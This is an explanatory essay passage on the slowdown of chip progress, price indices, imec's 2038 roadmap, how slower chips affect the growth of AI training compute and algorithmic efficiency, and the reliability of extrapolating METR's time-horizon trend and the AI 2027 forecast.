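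TSMC doesn't publish wafer prices, so nobody outside the industry can calculate the exact change. But chip makers have no obvious way to cut wafer costs by that much while adding more complex steps, so the old rate is almost certainly over at the leading edge. Wong, Koch and Chiang write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (2026) that improvements in scaling, power and chip cost have "slowed to a crawl". Older generations can still get cheaper as yields improve and manufacturers pay off their equipment.

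Market prices are an unreliable guide to this slowdown. Wong and colleagues also describe an enormous boom, in which customers can't get enough advanced processors or memory and manufacturers can't add capacity fast enough. Memory prices rose steeply in late 2025 because of a shortage, and when the shortage ends they may fall quickly even if the technology has hardly changed.

### How a price index can create a slowdown

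The Producer Price Index (PPI), the official US measure of what manufacturers charge, showed processor prices falling by 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) estimated that they fell by 43 percent a year over the same period. After five years at that rate, a dollar would buy about 17 times as much processor as at the start, compared with about 1.5 times at the official rate.

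The official index tracks the price of each chip model over time, an approach economists call the matched-model method. Suppose a company launches a $300 processor every year and each one is twice as fast as the last. If the company cuts the old model to $150 when the new one appears, the index falls by 50 percent. If the company leaves the old model at $300, the index doesn't change, even though buyers can get twice the speed for the same money.

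Intel changed its pricing in roughly this way. Byrne and colleagues found that its posted prices became much more stable over a chip's life during the 2000s. They therefore used a hedonic index, which puts a price on each feature, a method economists have also used for desktop computers. Their index closely matched the official one until 2004, and then the two diverged. The earlier match is good evidence that the gap comes from the change in pricing and not simply from a method that always finds faster price falls.

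The estimate still depends on how the economists measure quality. If a test score rises with every additional core, a chip with twice as many cores scores much higher, even if the buyer's software can use only one. Coyle and Hampton found that prices halved every 40 months from 2005 to 2015. At that rate, a dollar buys 2.8 times as much after five years, which is much closer to the official figure than to the hedonic one.

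Flamm's evidence concerns manufacturing costs, not quality-adjusted prices. Even if Byrne and colleagues are right about those prices, manufacturing costs could have been falling more slowly, because designers also improve chips without making transistors cheaper, and competition can reduce profit margins. So a fast fall in quality-adjusted prices doesn't show that the old decline in transistor costs continued. A flat official price index doesn't show that the decline stopped either, because a change in Intel's price list was enough to flatten the index.

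### The roadmap to 2038

Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most large chip makers, published a roadmap in June 2026 that extends to a 0.3-nanometre generation, A3, in 2038. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) describes the roadmap as a redefinition of Moore's law, because density now depends more on the size of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers assemble a chip. *imec 公布製程藍圖* (TechNews, 2026) also emphasises cell size, along with stacking, power delivery and cooling.

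快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026) puts the spacing between transistors at about 45 nanometres in 2028, 42 around 2030 and 39 in 2038, which adds only 15 percent to density over ten years. The height of a standard cell falls from about 64 nanometres in 2035 or 2036 to 50 in 2038, which adds another 28 percent in two or three years. Most of the remaining improvement has to come from building upwards.

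The main candidate is the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits use two types of transistor, which now sit side by side, and a CFET puts one on top of the other. In June imec expected the first ones in about 2033, but by November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said 2036. IBM is more optimistic about its own stacked design and says production could start within five years. TSMC has built a test circuit with about a thousand transistors, but no company has announced a production date for CFETs.

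Huawei already sells a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, that stacks blocks of logic instead of individual transistors. Huawei says the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 53.5 percent more than before. Stacking fits more transistors above each square millimetre without shrinking them, so it raises density more easily than it lowers cost.

Leading factories now use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Hutcheson (2026), in *The Chip Insider*, asks whether this was the last new wavelength, which would effectively end Moore's law. By Henderson's formula, engineers can still shrink features by using larger lenses. Raising the numerical aperture (NA) from 0.33 to 0.55, as the newest machines do, shrinks the smallest feature by 40 percent, though the depth of focus falls by almost two-thirds. Imec's A3 may need even larger lenses. Predicting a limit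 from wavelength alone would repeat the mistake of the 1970s, but each step now brings a smaller improvement and needs a much more expensive machine.

### Why Huang and Gelsinger disagreed

In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, declared Moore's law dead while defending the prices of new graphics cards. He argued that wafers had become much more expensive, so customers could no longer expect chips to get cheaper. A few days later Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, told developers that the law was alive and well. He expected the number of transistors in a chip package to grow from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030.

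Huang was talking about cost and Gelsinger about the number of transistors, so both could be right. Both also had commercial motives, since Huang had to justify higher prices and Gelsinger wanted customers and investors to believe in Intel's new factories. Gelsinger's version was also weaker than Moore's. A tenfold increase in eight years is a doubling every 29 months, and the transistors can be spread over any number of chips in the package. In late 2023 Gelsinger said the pace was closer to a doubling every three years.

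Nvidia's own B200 supports Gelsinger on transistor count and Huang on cost. It has 2.6 times as many transistors as the H100, which came out two years earlier, but it gets them mainly by using more silicon, with a second chip in the package.

The table lists the measures with their rates before and after they slowed. Rates for 2025 and later rely on companies' plans.

| Measure | Old rate | Latest rate | Source |
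|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Doubled every 32 months, 1971–2004 | Doubles every 27 years, 2004–2024 | Intel's published speeds |
| Computations per joule | Doubled every 1.57 years, from the 1950s | Doubled every 2.6 years, after 2000 | Koomey and Naffziger |
| Transistors per chip | Doubled every 24.5 months, 1971–2000 | Doubled every 3 years, 2017–2024 | Tuomi; Nvidia's specifications |
| Transistors per package | The same, with one chip per package | Doubled every 25 months, 2017–2024 | Nvidia's specifications |
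| Transistor density | Doubled every 33 months, up to 2013 | Doubles about every 10 years for logic, 2025–2029 | Burg and Ausubel; Tom's Hardware |
| Area of a memory cell | Halved every 3.5 years, 2011–2020 | Halves every 26 years, 2020–2028 | TSMC's cell sizes; 快科技; IT之家 |
| Manufacturing cost per transistor | Fell 20 to 30 percent a year | No public figure, but much slower at the leading edge | Flamm; Wong and colleagues |
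| Processor prices, adjusted for quality | Fell 35 percent a year, 1985–1996 | Fell 8 or 43 percent a year, 2008–2013, depending on the index | Tuomi; Byrne and colleagues |

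## What slower chip progress means for AI computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. No measure of chip progress has grown that fast, so most of the growth must come from something other than better chips.

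### What goes into a training run

Four numbers determine the total:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of training.

Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and developers might get 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 25,000 of these chips would carry out 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days.

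Epoch AI estimated how fast the main factors in AI training computing power grew from 2018. Chip speed rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training 1.53-fold. Chip speed doubled every two years, the rate Moore gave in 1975 for the number of transistors on a chip. On a logarithmic scale, chip speed accounts for just over a quarter of the growth in computing power, the number of chips for about 40 percent and longer training for a third.

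A split in dollar terms is more useful for forecasting because it separates engineering progress from investors' spending. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, the price-performance of AI chips grows 1.49-fold a year and the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold. Part of that growth in cost comes from longer runs, which occupy the hardware for more time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that run length grows about 1.4-fold a year. The value of the hardware in use at any one time therefore grows about 2.5-fold a year (3.5 / 1.4).

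| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of chips | 1.49-fold | 24% |
| Spending on hardware used at one time | 2.5-fold | 55% |
| Length of training | 1.4-fold | 20% |
| All three | 5.2-fold | |

The product is close to the measured fivefold growth, though partly by luck, because the rates come from different periods and sets of models.

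Training runs can't keep getting longer. On the current trend, the longest would last a full year around 2029, with a 90 percent range of 2026 to 2036. A developer who starts such a run commits to the chips and methods available at the start, so a rival who starts later with better ones can finish first. For this reason, Epoch AI expects that growth in compute could slow after 2027. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

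Developers could make up for slower chip progress by using more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers rose 1.9-fold a year, which is less than the 2.5-fold figure in the table. But a training run can use more than one supercomputer. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters of chips, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5.

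### Why AI chips improved faster than transistor density

Nvidia's 2025 GB300 processor has roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100. Epoch AI calculates that it costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore doubled every 21 months, while transistor density rose much more slowly.

The P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on a chip of 610 square millimetres. The GB300, like the B200, has 208 billion across two chips of about 800 square millimetres each. These figures allow a breakdown of the increase like the one Moore made in 1975.

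| Source of growth, 2016–2025 | Multiple | Doublings | Can engineers repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denser transistors | 5.2 | 2.4 | Only slowly, on TSMC's plans |
| More silicon per package | 2.6 | 1.4 | Yes, but each added chip costs money |
| Better use of each transistor | about 15 | 3.9 | In part |
| All three | about 200 | 7.6 | |

As in 1975, the largest factor is cleverness, and again much of it comes from changes that designers can make only once.

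One such change was to build units for a single kind of arithmetic. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, but an ordinary processor spends much of its area and power on fetching instructions and moving data. Since 2017, Nvidia's AI chips have had units that multiply a whole block of numbers with one instruction, which leaves more of the chip for arithmetic. Designers can still refine these units, but they can't repeat the gain from introducing them.

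Another was to use shorter numbers. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has to combine 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of bits, while one for 8-bit numbers combines only 64. Shorter numbers also take up less memory. On older Nvidia chips, halving the length usually doubled the speed, according to Vladimir Nesov in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), and on the newer Rubin chips, going from 16 bits to 8 raises it 4.4-fold. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, after which only two more are possible, and rounding errors can spoil training well before numbers are cut to one bit.

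Published trends treat the gain from shorter numbers differently. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts 32-bit performance, which leaves it out. Epoch AI counts bit-operations, a unit in which one 16-bit operation counts as two 8-bit ones, so a developer who switches to shorter numbers gets a gain on top of the trend. Coyle and Hampton held precision fixed, which helps explain their doubling time of 44 months for graphics processors.

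Larger packages raise performance per processor more than performance per dollar, and they need other scarce parts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processor chips, limited AI chip production in 2025.

The recent 1.49-fold rate of price-performance improvement is also less reliable than it looks, because it covers only the years since 2023 and nearly all of the improvement came in one step. Price-performance was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Prices also include Nvidia's high profit margin. Some of Google's own chips offer more performance per dollar, so competition could keep prices falling for a few years even if the technology stopped improving, but those price cuts would end once the margin had shrunk as far as it could.

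With density growing slowly and the one-time changes mostly made, a doubling time of four years for price-performance is a plausible pessimistic case.

### Slower chips with and without growing budgets

Suppose that training compute grows fourfold a year while price-performance doubles every two years. If price-performance instead doubled every four years, with spending and run length growing as before, it would double 1.25 times in five years rather than 2.5 times. The developer would then have 2^1.25, or about 2.4, times less compute. Because compute on the faster path doubles every six months, the developer would be only seven and a half months behind that path.

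In general, the delay after t years is

delay = t × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂) / G,

where T₁ and T₂ are the faster and slower doubling times of price-performance in years, and G is the number of times total compute doubles each year on the faster path. When spending grows quickly, G is large and the delay is short. If spending and run length are constant, G is just 1/T₁. With doubling times of two and four years, the delay is then half of all the time that has passed.

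The table follows both paths for ten years, with compute at the start equal to 1.

| Date | Chips double every two years | Chips double every four years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 1,024 | 431 | 7.5 months |
| Year 10, if spending keeps growing | about 1,050,000 | about 185,000 | 15 months |
| Year 10, if spending and run length stop growing in year 5 | 5,800 | 1,024 | 5 years |

In the last case, the developer with slower chips needs ten years to get as much compute as the other developer had after five. Most of that delay builds up after budgets stop growing, even though its chips improve at the same slow rate throughout.

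Spending can't grow at its present rate for long. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, triple the year before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These sums also pay for experiments and serving customers. If OpenAI's spending tripled every year, it would exceed $12 trillion in 2031, more than a third of what the American economy now produces in a year.

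The supply of chips sets a tighter limit. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute has been growing 3.6-fold a year, excluding the effect of longer runs. At these rates, the share of the world's new AI computing power that goes into the largest training run rises by more than 40 percent a year. The share starts small, so it can keep rising for a while, but it can't exceed 100 percent.

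Electricity would also become a problem. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that performance per watt rises 1.34-fold a year, doubling every 2.4 years, close to the latest rate for Koomey's law. At that rate, a developer would need 2.7 times as much power every year to increase computing speed 3.6-fold a year. The largest machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, already used about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

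### How earlier compute forecasts have fared

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. AI Impacts quotes OpenAI as saying that this compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, while doubling every 18 months would have increased it 12-fold. For its analysis, OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time.

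Researchers at Epoch AI later collected more than a hundred milestone models, the earliest from 1952. They found that compute doubled about every 20 months until deep learning took off around 2010, and every six months after that. From 2018 to 2026, OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by more than 250 million, while fivefold annual growth gives about 390,000. Extending OpenAI's trend would therefore give a figure roughly 700 times too high. Compute did keep growing exponentially, but five years of record-setting runs were a poor guide to its long-run rate.

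Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy forecast the cost of computing, spending and algorithmic progress separately instead of extending a single trend line. Cotra assumed that hardware price-performance would double about every two and a half years. If Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 years is right, that was too cautious, but over six years it would underestimate price-performance by only about a factor of two, far less than the error from extending OpenAI's line.

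In 2022, Epoch AI again used a single trend to project compute, but added a date at which growth would slow. In its model, compute doubles about every six months until spending can no longer grow faster than the economy, and then growth returns to the older rate of Moore's law. That date depends mainly on how fast computing gets cheaper.

| Scenario | Weight | Time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold | How long fast growth lasts |
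|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 75% | 12 years | 8 more years |
| Middle | 20% | 7 years | 12 more years |
| Bullish | 5% | 4 years | 18 more years |

The earliest of these dates is around 2030, so nobody can yet say whether growth will revert as the model assumes, but its assumptions about hardware can be checked. The cost of computing falls by a factor of 1.49 a year, or tenfold in 5.8 years, which is faster than in the scenario Epoch AI considered most likely. But developers offset this advantage by scaling faster. In the bearish scenario, spending has to grow 3.3-fold a year to keep compute doubling every six months. The cost of training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, so budgets are under at least as much strain as that scenario implied.

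The projected amounts look reasonable so far. The model's median projection for the largest training run is about 8 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 5 × 10^28 in 2030, which implies about 10^27 in 2027. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model, planned for January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

The median path is less trustworthy in its later years. It still doubles about every 13 months in the 2050s, compared with every 20 months under the old trend. The formula that blends the two growth rates also mistakenly gives the fast trend a weight of 0.61 at the reversion date, instead of the one half stated in the text, so fast growth lasts about 18 percent longer than intended.

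### How much comes from better algorithms

A developer can also get more capability from the same number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute newer methods need to reach a given level of capability. Multiplying it by training compute gives effective compute, the amount that older methods would have needed for the same result.

To compare models from different years, researchers need a common scale, because older models fail modern tests completely and new ones get nearly everything right on old tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that

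score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Since many models took several of the tests, the overlaps link models that never took the same one.

From this scale they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow about 30-fold a year. Improvements in chip price-performance account for only 12 percent of that growth on a logarithmic scale. If price-performance doubled every four years instead of every 1.7, effective compute after five years would be only about four months behind where it would otherwise have been.

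Sixfold a year is a rough estimate, because it treats capability as a single number and developers optimise for different things. Prices give it some support. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen 13-fold a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, put the fall at five- to tenfold. Dividing these figures by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chips leaves a fall of between three- and ninefold a year. The agreement is only approximate, because these are the costs of running a model rather than training it, and they also reflect competition between sellers.

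Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, provides more direct evidence. Its chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. The largest AI data centre, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s, could do 10^26 operations in about two days at 40 percent of peak speed.

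Kaplan's figures suggest that chips did not limit these models. They also cast some doubt on the fivefold trend, which depends partly on outside estimates. But as Nesov points out, "most" means that the largest Claude models may have used more. Epoch AI's trend follows the largest models of each period.

Part of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so not all of this improvement counts as algorithmic.

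Forecasts made in 2020 were much further off about algorithms than about chips. Cotra assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years, but a sixfold efficiency gain each year halves it in less than five months. Epoch AI's projection, which left out algorithms, had training compute passing the median of Cotra's "biological anchors" (rough estimates of the compute needed for a transformative AI model) in 2046. Adding a sixfold efficiency gain for every year since 2020 moves that date 18 years earlier, to 2028, which is a larger shift than any plausible change in chip prices could cause. The result depends on the anchors, which are very uncertain, and on gains continuing at scales that nobody has tried.

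### If algorithms need growing compute

If spending and run length stopped growing but algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, slower chips would leave effective compute only about six months behind where it would otherwise be after five years. The delay could be much longer if algorithmic progress depends on growing compute.

One reason to expect this is that some methods work better at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with mixture of experts, a design in which each input uses only part of the model. In its invented numbers, the design saves about 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Someone who measures the gain after years of growth in compute will credit the algorithm with a benefit it would not have had at the old scale.

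Davidson thinks the resulting error is small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, so compute has little time to grow in between. In his example, which is also invented and covers a full year, the company's 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods when compared at 2026 scale, and 2.5 times as efficient at 2025 scale. The gap is modest for one year, but it compounds to a factor of four over five years, which is larger than the effect of the slower chips in the worked example. Estimates that compare models released many years apart, at very different scales, may be more inflated.

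Researchers also need compute to find and test new methods. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Slower growth in compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, though nobody has measured by how much.

### The argument that chips will cap AI

The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI will level off within about a factor of ten of human knowledge, because growing processing power made modern AI possible and Moore's law is reaching its limits. Better algorithms might offer a way around this, but according to the essay they would probably run into limits too. It gives the example of sorting, where the largest gain came between the bubble sort of 1956 and the quicksort of 1959, and later methods were only slightly better.

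The essay is right that chip progress has slowed, but it leaves out spending, which produced most of the growth in training compute. Slower chip progress also doesn't imply a ceiling, since growth can continue exponentially at a lower rate. The argument becomes much stronger once budgets stop growing, because chip progress then determines how fast compute can grow.

The sorting example shows that algorithms can have hard limits. Mathematicians can prove the minimum number of comparisons needed by any method that sorts by comparing items, and later improvements on quicksort were small because it is already close to that minimum on average. But nobody has a comparable proof for training an AI model. One commenter argues that much more efficient training methods must exist, because people learn from far less data than language models do. The essay's author answers that evolution may have done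 much of the learning in advance, which would make the human brain a weaker precedent for such methods.

The other main obstacle the essay identifies is data. More compute helps only if developers have more data to train on, and they already use much of the internet. This concern was reasonable for models that learn only by predicting text, but reinforcement learning weakens it because models can generate their own practice material wherever a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The concern still applies where checking an answer requires a slow experiment, as in much of biology, and faster chips would not remove it.

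## Whether AI capability trends can be extrapolated in the same way

Training compute is an input, and most forecasters care more about what AI models will be able to do with it. Nobody can count capability the way engineers count transistors. AI's closest equivalent to Moore's law is the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that a time horizon is a statistical estimate rather than a direct measurement. It depends on the tasks and formula used to calculate it as well as on the model.

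### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do self-contained tasks that a program can score. Usually about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When it has no valid times, it uses an expert's estimate, as it did for 29 percent of the 228 tasks that Nguyen and Fithian analysed.

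Each model then attempts the same tasks, normally six times each, and METR fits a curve to its results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t.

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), if the best models complete a task half the time, the best models will complete it 80 percent of the time after the time horizon has doubled twice. The 80 percent horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which makes β about 0.69. A model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour would succeed on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Both horizons doubled about every 212 days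 in METR's 2025 data, so using the 80 percent horizon lowers the trend line without changing its slope.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of the measure. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

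### From seven months to 3.6

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The later revision, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), reports that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month within five years.

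Growth has since been faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months and report horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold | 380-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 100-fold | about 100,000-fold |

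A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach it around September 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and in the middle of 2028 if it is seven months. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the dates are autumn 2028 and the middle of 2030.

In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the trend at that time, a doubling every seven months, would have brought them to about 7 hours by November 2026. The new figure is nearly four times that, a level the old trend would have reached only 13 months later, at the end of 2027. Extrapolation underestimated progress, but it gave a much better forecast than assuming that progress would stop.

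Adjusting a forecast for the latest news is also hard. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent chance of a value between 15 and 40. Within two months METR had estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November estimate of 27 hours is close to the 24 she first predicted. METR changed the tasks in between, so the forecast isn't a clear success, but it looks better now than it did in March.

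### When the tasks change

The transistor count of a 1971 chip is fixed, but the measured time horizon of an old AI model can change when METR changits set of test tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, which changed the estimated doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
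| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is a weak test of the change, because METR reused the old scores for models from before 2023 instead of rerunning them. The effect on later models was large. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Neither model had changed, but the measured growth between them rose from 26-fold to 61-fold.

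METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that were supposed to take eight hours or more. By May 2026 it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it moved to longer and harder tasks. On the January tasks, the best model of November 2025 had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Combining that figure with the 27-hour horizon from a year later gives a doubling time of five months. Because the two sets of tasks differ, this result doesn't refute METR's estimate of 3.6 months, but it is a reason not to combine the two series and calculate a rate from the result.

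Errors in METR's human completion times affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could all be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. At the current rate, that would shift every forecast date by about four months. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the error would grow with task length and change the growth rate as well. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

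Successive doublings in the length of task AI can complete may not be equal steps. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data, rather than assuming, how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that improves slightly in that range can gain almost four doublings, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

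This undermines part of METR's trend line more than the whole. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to hours, the points almost coincided with METR's. They add that the relationship between ability and hours may not hold for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the range where forecasters now need it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that if test scores can only rank models, they can't show whether progress is speeding up. That applies fully to most tests but less to the time horizon, because hours are a meaningful unit. Even so, a steady rise in hours may not mean a steady rise in usefulness.

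### Few models, chosen for their scores

The record before 2023 consists of three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The faster trend since 2024 covers less than three years. Even if AI progress varied from year to year only as much as transistor costs did, a five-year forecast based on three years of data would have an uncertainty band about one and a half times as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as a forecast based on the 37 years of transistor data.

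With so little data, the apparent rate depends on when someone measures it. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for time horizons at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Greenblatt also recalled reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might jump to 8 hours by that date as companies scaled up reinforcement learning, but GPT-5 had just measured a little over two hours.

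METR's choice of models also affects the line. It does not test every release, and at one point its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a horizon. It fits the trend only to models that led the field when they came out, and the January update had 11 of these. This selection, like the one in Moore's 1975 graph, suits a question about the frontier. But a model counts as the leader partly because its estimate is high, so a model whose horizon is overestimated is more likely to be included. The possible error is large for some models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, whose 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When errors grow as horizons lengthen, this selection exaggerates the later points most and makes the line too steep.

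### The curve in AI 2027

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR rejects S-curves because growth has shown no sign of slowing. Models have far exceeded the ceiling of Ge and colleagues' S-curve, though S-curves with much higher ceilings still fit.

The most disputed alternative is a curve that rises faster than an exponential. The model behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027, included such a curve. The forecasters, who now work as the AI Futures Project, considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

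In their faster-than-exponential version, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, this approaches 10T, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the current doubling time. Both curves in the table start from a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Months from now | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
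|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10-fold | 14-fold |
| 24 | 100-fold | 1,400-fold |
| 36 | 1,000-fold | infinite |

Recent data can't easily distinguish the exponential from the accelerating curve. If both are traced back from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026, the exponential gives 34 minutes for March 2025 and the accelerating curve gives 90 minutes. METR's estimate at the time was about an hour, between the two.

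In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that much of the critique concerned the lack of justification for this curve. The paper's author had already set the curve's probability to about zero when experimenting with the forecasters' code. One of the forecasters had originally put it at 45 percent, before counting any help from AI in research. Under the formula, the date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends on T but not on the starting horizon, so models that could handle only a fraction of a second of work would reach it as soon as models that could handle four hours. A forecaster answered that they would have thought such a curve much less likely at shorter horizons, so the assumption was tailored to the models of the day.

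There is a reasonable argument for some acceleration. An AI that succeeded more than half the time on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. So if AI can ever match people on projects of every length, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. But this argument doesn't show when the acceleration would start, and it doesn't support the 10 percent figure in particular.

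In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters rejected most of the criticisms but admitted "a few outright errors". Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved one median date for a superhuman AI programmer from August 2027 to November 2029, a large shift given that it involved no new data about AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent.

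### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would apply only to a certain kind of task. Epoch AI found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

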